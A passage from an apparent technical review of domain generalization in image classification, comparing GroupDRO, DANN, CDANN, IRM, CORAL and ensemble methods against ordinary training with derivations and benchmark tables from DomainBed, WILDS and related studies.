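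### When the minority group itself changes

GroupDRO assumes that each group looks the same at test as in training. This is a strong assumption for a group with only 56 images, which may not represent all waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues tested it by changing the smallest group between training and test:

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Smallest group at test | GroupDRO, original data | GroupDRO, changed group |
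|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Upright digits | Digits rotated by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl, such as mallards | Seabirds, such as gulls | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses | 89.3% | 59.8% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, and the original Waterbirds figure comes from a version with corrected labels. The drop on Waterbirds is small, and the result on the changed Colored MNIST varied by about eight points between runs. The drop of almost 30 points on CelebA is much clearer. The test images also differ from the original ones, though, so some of this drop may arise because blond men with glasses are harder to classify regardless of the training images.

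Jo and colleagues extended GroupDRO to allow for such changes. For each training example, their method shifts the network's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the shifted features with GroupDRO's group weights. The largest allowed shift is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $\epsilon$ is a setting and $n_g$ is the group's size, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on the changed data rose to 71.8% on Colored MNIST, 93.7% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA. The CelebA result is 12 points above GroupDRO's but 18 points below the 90.4% the same method reached on the original data.

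## What does CDANN gain by hiding the domain from the features?

GroupDRO changes the weight of each domain's loss, so it keeps any cue that works in every training domain. Class-conditional adversarial training (CDANN) instead trains the featurizer until another network can no longer predict from the features which domain an image came from, among images of the same class. The assumption is that features with the same distribution in every training domain will keep that distribution in a new domain, so the classifier will still work there. In chest X-rays, this should remove scanner-specific grain from the features but keep the signs of disease.

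### Training against a discriminator

CDANN extends an earlier method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, added a third part to the usual featurizer $\phi$ and classifier $w$. This part, the discriminator $D$, predicts the domain from the features. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the features of a batch of images from different domains.
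2. Predict each image's class with the classifier and its domain with the discriminator, and compute a loss for each prediction.
3. Update the classifier to lower the class loss, and the discriminator to lower the domain loss.
4. Update the featurizer to lower the class loss and raise the domain loss.

With $d_i$ for the domain of image $i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell\big(D(\phi(x_i)),\,d_i\big)$$

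A gradient reversal layer between the featurizer and the discriminator lets ordinary software do all of this in one pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged during the forward computation and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

Suppose strengthening a colour feature would lower the class loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. ERM would strengthen the feature. With $\lambda = 1$, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so DANN weakens it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so DANN strengthens it slightly.

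Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation, where the discriminator compares labelled source images with unlabelled target images. They took the idea from a bound on the error in the target domain. Leaving out terms for the limited sample size, it is

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + d + \varepsilon^{*}$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the classifier's error in the source domain, and $d$ measures how well a discriminator can separate the two domains. The last term, $\varepsilon^{*}$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both domains. DANN lowers the first two terms.

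In domain generalization there are no target images, so the discriminator can only compare the training domains with one another, and the bound doesn't directly cover the new domain. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) examined this use of DANN in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* and concluded that it is less straightforward than it seems.

### Why DANN fails when class proportions differ

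Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs, 90 of cats and 10 of dogs, and 100 drawings, 10 of cats and 90 of dogs. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of images "cat" in both. Whatever that share is, the error rates on photographs and drawings add up to at least 80%. If it is 50%, for example, the classifier mislabels at least 40 photographs and 40 drawings. To align the domains completely, the featurizer would have to give 80 photographed cats the same features as 80 drawn dogs.

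In these data, an image's class is evidence of its domain. Nine out of ten cat images are photographs, so features that identify cats also help the discriminator identify the domain. DANN therefore penalizes these features along with those that detect pencil strokes, even though the classifier needs them to recognize cats.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound for tasks with two classes:

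$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance compares the class proportions and the second compares the features. The bound applies when the class distance is at least as large as the feature distance, and it rises as the features become more alike. For the cats and dogs, the class distance is 0.73, so perfectly matched features give a combined error of at least 0.27. The direct count gives 0.80, so the bound is loose here. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match features and minimize the source error are fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ.

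Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to adapt between three digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising, so a developer without target labels would not see the decline.

### Aligning the features within each class

*Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced CDANN to avoid this problem. CDANN uses a separate discriminator $D_j$ for each class $j$. The cat discriminator is trained only on cats to tell photographs from drawings, and the dog discriminator does the same for dogs. Cat features no longer have to resemble dog features, even if the proportions of cats and dogs differ between photographs and drawings.

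A rare class may have too few images to train its own discriminator well. Li and colleagues therefore add a discriminator $D_0$ that sees all classes, with weights that make them equally common in each domain. With $K$ classes, an image of class $y$ in domain $m$ gets the weight

$$\beta^{m}(y)=\frac{N^{m}}{K\,N^{m}_{y}}$$

where $N^m$ is the number of images in the domain and $N^m_y$ the number that belong to class $y$. Among the photographs, each cat has a weight of 100/(2 × 90) = 0.56 and each dog a weight of 100/(2 × 10) = 5, so both classes have a total weight of 50. The full objective is

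$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{D_0,\dots,D_K}\ \ L_{\text{class}}(\phi,w)-\lambda\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K}L_j(\phi,D_j)+L_0(\phi,D_0)\Big)$$

where $L_j$ is the domain loss on images of class $j$ and $L_0$ is the weighted domain loss on all images.

CDANN needs each class to appear in at least two domains. If all the cats are photographs, the correct answer for the cat discriminator is always "photograph", and the featurizer learns nothing from it about how photographs differ from drawings.

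Li and colleagues compared CDANN with ERM and with aligning whole domains, as DANN does. The table gives accuracy averaged over the held-out domains. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle, and the researchers randomly varied the class sizes.

| Dataset | ERM | Whole domains aligned | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| VLCS | 67.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
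| PACS | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

Conditioning on the class improved on whole-domain alignment by about one point. On PACS, the class discriminators alone scored 69.3%, slightly better than the full method.

Class proportions can still cause trouble in domain adaptation, because the target images have no class labels and a class-conditional method has to guess their classes. *RLSbench* (2023) reports that popular adaptation methods tend to do worse than training on the source alone when class proportions change severely. Two corrections made methods such as CDANN significantly better than source-only training. The first balances the classes during training, using predicted classes for the target, and the second adjusts the final classifier to the target's estimated class proportions.

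### Matched features can still give wrong predictions

Alignment can do harm even when class proportions are equal across domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A rule that assigns class 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains.

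Suppose the featurizer now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But class 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that is right about a feature value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. In terms of the earlier bound, alignment has reduced $d$ to 0 but raised $\varepsilon^*$ from 0 to 1.

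CDANN would detect this reversal between two training domains because it uses the class labels from both, but it can't do so in a new domain.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that alignment within classes can fail too. In its example, a stable quantity $x_c$ determines the class, which is positive when $x_c$ is at least 0. The model's inputs are $x_1$, which is $x_c$ plus an offset that differs between domains, and $x_2$, the offset itself.

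| Domain | Offset | $x_c$, negative class | $x_c$, positive class | $x_1$, negative class | $x_1$, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Second training domain | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test domain | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution in both training domains, so it satisfies CDANN's requirement. A classifier that thresholds $x_1$ at 1.5 makes no training errors. In the test domain, it gets every negative example right but only a quarter of the positive ones, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The feature $x_1 - x_2$ would give the right answer in every domain, but CDANN penalizes it because its distribution within each class differs between the training domains.

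This failure happens because the stable quantity varies between domains, even among examples of the same class. Such variation is common in practice. For example, handwriting and the bodies in medical images differ between groups of people.

### Feature collapse

A featurizer can also hide the domain by giving all images nearly identical features. The class loss prevents a complete collapse, but it does little to stop all cat images from getting almost the same features.

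In *Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization* (2022), Zhu, Lu and colleagues looked for this on PACS. They trained networks with ERM for 600 steps, then switched to DANN or CDANN. They measured the feature space in several ways, including the number of bits needed to encode the features at a fixed precision. All the measures stayed stable with ERM and dropped sharply after the switch. Some shrinkage is intended, since both methods are meant to remove information about the domain, but too much may also remove details that the classifier would need in a new domain.

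In *Supplementary Material for Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization*, Zhu and colleagues report the same collapse on VLCS but no significant collapse on iWildCam. They suggest that a discriminator is hard to train with 323 domains and so has little influence on the features.

To test whether collapse does harm, they added a penalty to DANN that keeps the number of bits steady. On Camelyon17, the penalty raised accuracy in the new hospital from 65.6% to 73.8%, compared with 70.3% for ERM. Results varied by seven or eight points between runs, but an average gain of this size over ten runs is probably not due to chance. On PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images, the penalty made little difference.

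Alignment may also help less than its designers assumed. On PACS, ERM's features were already grouped by class rather than by domain, with small clusters of images from the same domain inside each group. Neither DANN nor CDANN removed these clusters. The next table shows how the methods did on four WILDS datasets with new test domains. The F1 score for iWildCam accounts for both missed animals and false identifications.

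| Dataset and measure | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| iWildCam, F1 score | 31.0 | 27.9 | 32.7 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Amazon, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

CDANN did at least as well as DANN on all four, which fits the argument for conditioning on the class. It beat ERM on only two, by less than two points on each.

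### Shortcuts that occur in every domain

Alignment removes differences between domains, so it does not target a shortcut that looks the same in all of them. Colored MNIST comes close to this case. Red and green each cover half the images in both training domains, so DANN's discriminator cannot distinguish the domains by colour alone. It cannot distinguish them by shape alone either. Using both helps slightly, because colour and shape agree in 65% of images in one domain and 70% in the other. Complete alignment would therefore allow the network to use colour or shape but not both. The fully aligned network with the lowest training loss follows colour and scores 10% at test.

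Removing colour helps CDANN hide the domain, but only slightly. Within a class, the matching colour appears in 90% of examples in one domain and 80% in the other. The best discriminator that uses colour is right only 55% of the time, with an average loss of 0.683, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Removing colour therefore raises the domain loss by 0.010, but it also raises the class loss by 0.21, from 0.35 with both cues to 0.56 with shape alone. Removing colour improves the overall objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 21. If colour agreed with the label equally often in both domains, removing it would not improve the objective at any $\lambda$.

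CDANN also trails ERM on PACS in the DomainBed results that Zhu and colleagues list. In the same results, DANN scored 10.0% and CDANN 10.2% with reversed colours, about the same as ERM. Models were selected using held-out data from the training domains, which favours those that use colour, so these scores can't show whether some setting of CDANN would have learned shape.

Mahajan and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial data. Each example had a simple cue and a more complex but stable one. The simple cue was 0% noisy in one training domain, 10% in the other and 100% at test. ERM, DANN and CDANN were all at least 94% accurate in both training domains, but their test accuracy was 57.6%, 53.0% and 55.9%, respectively. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the simple cue first and kept it because they could shift its values within each class until the domains matched.

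Accuracy rose to 77.8% when training instead made features similar across domains for examples with the same value of the stable cue. This requires knowing the stable cue in advance.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain such failures by comparing what each method keeps constant across domains:

| Method | What should be the same in every domain | In symbols |
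|---|---|---|
| DANN | The distribution of the features | $P(\phi(x))$ |
| CDANN | The distribution of the features within each class | $P(\phi(x)\mid y)$ |
| IRM | The distribution of the label for given features | $P(y\mid\phi(x))$ |

They prove that no single requirement of this kind suits every shift. The right one depends on why a side attribute, such as colour, is correlated with the class. Features should be independent of the attribute within each class if the class causes the attribute or if data selection links the two. If a third factor influences both, that requirement is wrong, and the features should be independent of the attribute across all classes together.

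On the CACM paper's version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 30.9%. C-MMD, which has the same aim as CDANN but compares average features instead of training a discriminator, scored 29.4%. CACM reached 70.4% by hiding the colour rather than the domain, but it needs a colour label for each training image and knowledge of how colour relates to the class.

### Adversarial adaptation on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

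In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial methods on three datasets with known shortcuts. They tested DANN in its original adaptation form and CDAN, an adaptation method whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions. They did not test CDANN. In each dataset, the three larger groups formed the labeled source domain and the smallest group was the unlabeled target domain. The table shows accuracy on the smallest group.

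| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| GroupDRO with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Kim and colleagues found that DANN and CDAN did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though they chose each adaptation method's settings using a small labelled sample from the target domain. They attribute this to the methods aligning the shortcut features instead of the features that determine the class.

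The class proportions probably also contributed, since each target domain contains only one class. On Waterbirds, 22% of the source images show waterbirds, but all the target images do. A classifier with perfectly aligned features and no source errors would label 22% of the target images as waterbirds, so only 22% of its labels would be correct. The same methods can help when the class proportions are similar in both domains. Kim and colleagues adapted from MNIST to USPS, a collection of digits from envelopes, using 100 unlabelled target images per class. DANN raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.0%, and CDAN raised it to 80.8%.

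These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how CDANN performs with several labelled domains. If the 56 waterbirds on land had domain labels, CDANN could compare them with the waterbirds on water. The background would reveal the domain within that class, so CDANN's training would discourage features that encode the background. But a developer with those labels could also use GroupDRO, which reached 90.6% in the same test.

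## Do these methods beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks?

On the standard image benchmarks, well-tuned ERM does about as well as the domain generalization methods compared with it under equal conditions. The best-known evidence comes from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite. Before it, researchers usually chose their own datasets, network and tuning procedure to test a new method, so a reported gain could have come from any of these choices rather than the method.

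### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods on seven datasets. The methods included ERM, inter-domain mixup, RSC, IRM, GroupDRO and CDANN, but not CutMix or spectral decoupling. The datasets were Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome (65 classes in four domains, such as clip art and product pictures), TerraIncognita (photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains).

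For each method and each held-out domain, they followed the same procedure:

1. Split the images of every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each on the large parts of the training domains.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks with a fixed selection rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the large part of the held-out domain.

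They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. Each run included a new search for settings, so the reported uncertainty also covers luck in tuning. The table shows results for networks chosen by their accuracy on small held-out parts of the training domains. The average includes Rotated MNIST, where all these methods scored about 98%.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
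|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 52.1% | 77.4% | 84.6% | 68.1% | 47.9% | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| RSC | 51.7% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 46.6% | 38.9% | 66.1% |
| CDANN | 51.7% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 65.8% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 52.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 66.0% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 64.8% |
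| CORAL | 51.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 67.5% |

CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across domains, had the highest average accuracy, 0.9 points above ERM, but no method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. IRM and GroupDRO trailed ERM mostly because of their results on DomainNet. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.9% for ERM, 70.6% for IRM and 70.1% for GroupDRO.

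Near-ties with ERM occur partly because many of the methods add a penalty to ERM and behave like it when the penalty weight is small enough. A search over settings can therefore usually find a network about as good as ERM's.

ERM also did better than expected from earlier papers. On four of the datasets it averaged 81.9%, while the best published competitor on each averaged 81.6%. The exception was PACS, where RSC's published figure was 87.8%. RSC reached only 85.2% in DomainBed, perhaps because its inventors had compared settings on the held-out domains.

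Much of ERM's strong performance came from using a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five non-MNIST datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. This gain is larger than any method's lead over ERM in the table, so a new method tested on a large network could easily seem better than ERM tested on a small one.

### Three rules for choosing a network

A developer has to choose among the 20 networks without knowing how they will do in the new domain. DomainBed includes three selection rules. Suppose sketches are the held-out domain of PACS:

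- Training-domain validation compares the networks on the small parts of the photos, paintings and cartoons. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three networks with each combination of settings, leaving out a different training domain each time, and tests each network on the domain it has not seen. The settings with the best average are then used to train a final network on all three domains. This assumes that sketches differ from the training domains in roughly the way those domains differ from one another.
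- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, compares the networks on the small part of the sketches. A developer would have no such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods. It can still show whether good settings exist. To limit the advantage, they allowed only one check per combination of settings, at the end of training.

The choice of rule changes the average accuracy of every method:

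| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| RSC | 66.1% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| CDANN | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. Their results support this for training-domain and test-domain validation, but CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. About two thirds of that lead comes from TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST, where results varied a lot between repeats.

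### Why the selection rule matters most for shortcuts

In Colored MNIST, the rule for selecting models can determine whether a method seems to work. When the domain with the reversed colour-label correlation is held out, a network that uses colour gets 85% accuracy on training-domain validation, while one that uses shape gets 75%. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore rejects the shape-based networks that IRM should produce.

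Leave-one-domain-out validation makes the same mistake. A colour network trained on the 80% domain scores 90% on the other, and one trained on the 90% domain scores 80%, so colour again averages 85%. The results in the reversed domain follow this pattern:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
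| Inter-domain mixup | 10.1% | 10.2% | 28.6% |
| RSC | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.2% |
| CDANN | 10.2% | 9.9% | 33.8% |
| GroupDRO | 10.0% | 10.2% | 36.8% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 23.1% | 58.5% |

IRM's 23.1% has a standard error of almost 11 points, so it is probably due to one unusually good repeat out of three. With test-domain validation, IRM beats ERM by 30 points, so the search found settings that reduce reliance on colour. The other two validation rules mostly did not select them.

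The averages for Colored MNIST show little of how the methods perform in the reversed domain. With training-domain validation, IRM has an average accuracy of 52.0% and ERM 51.5%, although both get nine out of ten images wrong in the reversed domain. With test-domain validation, IRM averages 67.7% and ERM 57.8%, and the whole difference comes from the reversed domain.

When either of the other two domains is used for testing, the training data include the reversed domain. Colour then agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so even ERM learns shape and scores about 72%. Leave-one-domain-out validation lowers this score too, to about 50%, probably because it can select a network that has learned almost nothing. Such a network scores 50% on the reversed domain, whereas a network that learned to rely on colour in the 80% domain scores 10%.

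Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. They also ask researchers to disclose any use of test-domain data.

### What the negative result covers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can prove a general claim such as "this method does not beat ERM". Their result holds for the networks, image alterations and search ranges they used, and they accept that better implementations of some methods may improve on ERM. More tuning of the same kind seems unlikely to change ERM's score much, since with training-domain validation it reached 85.5% on PACS after 20 trials and 85.2% after 100.

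They also question how realistic the datasets are, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would just collect and label some. They suggest more realistic tasks, such as classifying medical images from different hospitals. They don't know how much improvement is possible, because a network trained on photographs may lack the information it needs to recognize a cartoon. A separate question is whether these datasets contain harmful shortcuts.

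### Four sources of error in a new domain

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, look for the point at which a network fails. They measure four error rates, using a linear classifier wherever they fit a new one to the network's features:

- $e'_0$ is the network's error in the training domains.
- $e'_1$ is the error in the new domains of a classifier fitted to features from those domains.
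- $e'_2$ is the error in the new domains of a single classifier fitted to features from the training and new domains together.
- $e'_3$ is the network's actual error in the new domains.

The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1-e'_0) + (e'_2-e'_1) + (e'_3-e'_2)$$

Suppose the four error rates are 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Two percentage points of the final error come from a poor fit to the training data. Another three arise because the features don't separate the classes well in the new domain, and five because no single classifier suits both old and new domains. The remaining 20 come from the choice of classifier, since a better one exists for the same features. The calculation can't be used to prevent a failure, only to diagnose it, because it needs labels from the new domain.

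Galstyan and colleagues found different failures on two datasets. One was a version of Colored MNIST with five domains, each with its own set of colours for the digits. All the methods, including ERM, produced features that were similar across the training domains but not in new ones. The features still separated the digits within each new domain, but the error there was usually above 80% because the classifier didn't suit those domains. One exception, a method that penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain, had an error of 9% at the right penalty weight, but a larger weight made the features collapse.

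On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with hospitals as domains, the better networks' largest source of error was that their features separated tumour from healthy tissue poorly in the test hospital. Greater similarity between features across hospitals was not associated with lower error. Even under ERM, the features became more similar during training while their quality in the test hospital got worse.

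Galstyan and colleagues then kept the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only the classifier. ERM's error in the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the fixed features can't take all the credit. The comparison among methods on the same fixed features is cleaner:

| Method on fixed features | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
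|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Spectral decoupling did better than standard ERM, but simply switching off weight decay worked at least as well.

The same experiments also tested selecting models by their accuracy on a whole domain set aside for validation. On Colored MNIST, accuracy in the validation domain predicted accuracy in the test domain well for some methods, with a correlation of 0.98 in the best case, but the correlation for DANN was 0.31. On Camelyon17 there was practically no correlation, so a network's accuracy at one new hospital was of little use for predicting its accuracy at another.

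### Label noise and memorization

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, ask when ERM should rely on a shortcut. Their answer involves label noise, meaning that some training labels are wrong at random. A model with enough capacity can fit such data by using the stable cue and memorizing the mislabeled examples, or by using the shortcut and memorizing every example whose label the shortcut predicts incorrectly. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with smaller weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger.

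Let $n$ be the number of examples, $\gamma$ the share in which the shortcut agrees with the true label, and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels. With the stable cue, the model has to memorize $\eta n$ examples. With the shortcut, it has to memorize $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more than that. Qiao and Low prove for linear models that the shortcut solution is likely to have the smaller weights if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

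The left side is the extra weight that the stable cue needs because it is harder to learn, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorize one example. With 1,000 correctly labeled examples and $\gamma = 0.95$, a model that uses the shortcut must memorize 50 more examples than one that uses the stable cue. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the shortcut model must memorize 275 examples and the stable-cue model 250, a difference of only 25. Label noise therefore reduces the extra memorization that the shortcut requires, while more data increases it.

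IRM should resist this because its penalty discourages memorization. In Qiao and Low's formula for a single example with $\lambda = 100$, the penalty outweighs the ordinary loss while the logit for the given label is between about 0.01 and 1.26. This creates a barrier to memorization, although the penalty fades once a network passes it. On Colored MNIST, ERM did about as well as IRM with almost no label noise, but IRM did much better as noise increased.

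The advantage did not carry over to real images. With 25% of the labels wrong, IRM scored between 1.0 and 4.1 points below ERM on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, even though Qiao and Low chose the networks using test-domain data. Mixup, which their theory gives no special protection, matched ERM on VLCS and beat it on the other three by up to 2.8 points.

They also split Waterbirds into two domains, one with twice as many unusual images as the other. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.5% for ERM. With 10% label noise, IRM's was 63.3% and ERM's was 64.6%.

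Qiao and Low offer several possible reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorization. Some shortcuts may not be easier to learn than the real cue. For example, gender in CelebA may be harder to recognize than hair colour. The domains may also be too similar. In the split Waterbirds data, the shortcut's strength differs by less than two percentage points between domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. When domains have different shortcuts, learning all of them may be harder than learning the one cue that works everywhere, so ERM could already benefit from pooling the data.

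### Constraints that discard useful information

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, trace the problem to the constraints the methods impose. They identify two necessary conditions for a model to be optimal in every domain. It must be optimal in each training domain, and its features must keep all the information about the stable cause of the label. The features may also contain other information.

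Most methods aim for something stronger than the necessary conditions that would guarantee success, such as features that contain only stable information. With a few training domains, nobody can check whether a method has achieved this. Trying to achieve it can break the necessary conditions, as DANN can when class proportions differ across domains.

When Vuong and colleagues increased the weight of IB-IRM's information-bottleneck penalty from 1 to 100 on PACS, accuracy on photographs stayed near 97%, but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. The penalty evidently removed cues needed to recognize sketches.

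Their own method aligns features only among images that receive similar predictions. It averaged 64.6% on five DomainBed datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 62.0% for CDANN. This result fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because the experiment doesn't measure whether CDANN's features lost stable information. The new method also scored below CDANN on VLCS.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained networks of the same design on PACS with and without alignment. Accuracy was 89.1% without alignment and fell to 87.1% when they aligned each class across all the training domains. Their own method, MESSI, reached 90.9%. It divides the work among several small subnetworks and learns which classes and domains each should align.

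They also varied the number of training domains in a mixture of Rotated and Colored MNIST while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. As they added domains, CORAL's accuracy first rose and then fell. It ended 2.6 points below its peak with weak alignment and 7.9 points below with the strongest alignment. This may be because features that must look alike in many different domains retain too little information about the class.

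### Methods that do beat ERM

The most consistent improvements over ERM have come from combining networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Weight averaging combines the weights of several networks, or of one network at several points in training, into a single network that runs as fast as an ordinary one.

SWAD, which averages weights from one training run, scored an average of 66.9% in the comparison by Vuong and colleagues, 3.6 points above ERM. Adding CDANN to SWAD left the average almost unchanged at 66.8%, and adding IRM lowered it to 65.4%. As in DomainBed, almost all of the drop with IRM came from DomainNet. Vuong and colleagues suggest that combining networks helps because different networks learn different cues, so the combination is more likely to include the stable cue.

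Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single training run. Mixout, which is unrelated to MixUp, starts from a pretrained network and temporarily restores a random share of its original weights at each training step. For ResNet-50, restoring 80% worked best. They compared Mixout with methods including DiWA, which averages the weights of 18 separately trained networks.

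| Method | Training cost relative to ERM | TerraIncognita | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| CORAL | 1 | 50.6% | 67.3% |
| Ensemble of 18 networks | 18 | 54.1% | 68.8% |
| DiWA | 18 | 55.7% | 69.0% |
| High-rate Mixout | 0.73 | 58.4% | 69.1% |

Most of Mixout's lead over ERM comes from TerraIncognita, and Mixout did slightly worse than ERM on VLCS and DomainNet. ERM's average on the same five datasets was 63.3% in DomainBed, so changes in the training set-up alone raised it by about 4.5 points, which is more than any of these methods gained over ERM.

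Nguyen and colleagues list results for four of these datasets. With ResNet-50, ERM averaged 59.8%, CORAL 58.1% and the best of five methods 61.9%. CORAL, the winner in DomainBed, was behind ERM in both newer comparisons. With a small vision transformer, a different type of network, ERM reached 61.9% and MESSI 66.2%. MESSI's gain is clear, but training it took about 12 times as long as training a ResNet-50 with ERM.

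Combining networks does not specifically target shortcuts. If all 18 networks in an ensemble rely on colour, their average prediction will too. The gains on these benchmarks therefore don't show that the combined networks would do better when a familiar cue's relationship to the label reverses.

### Video, sound and other combined inputs

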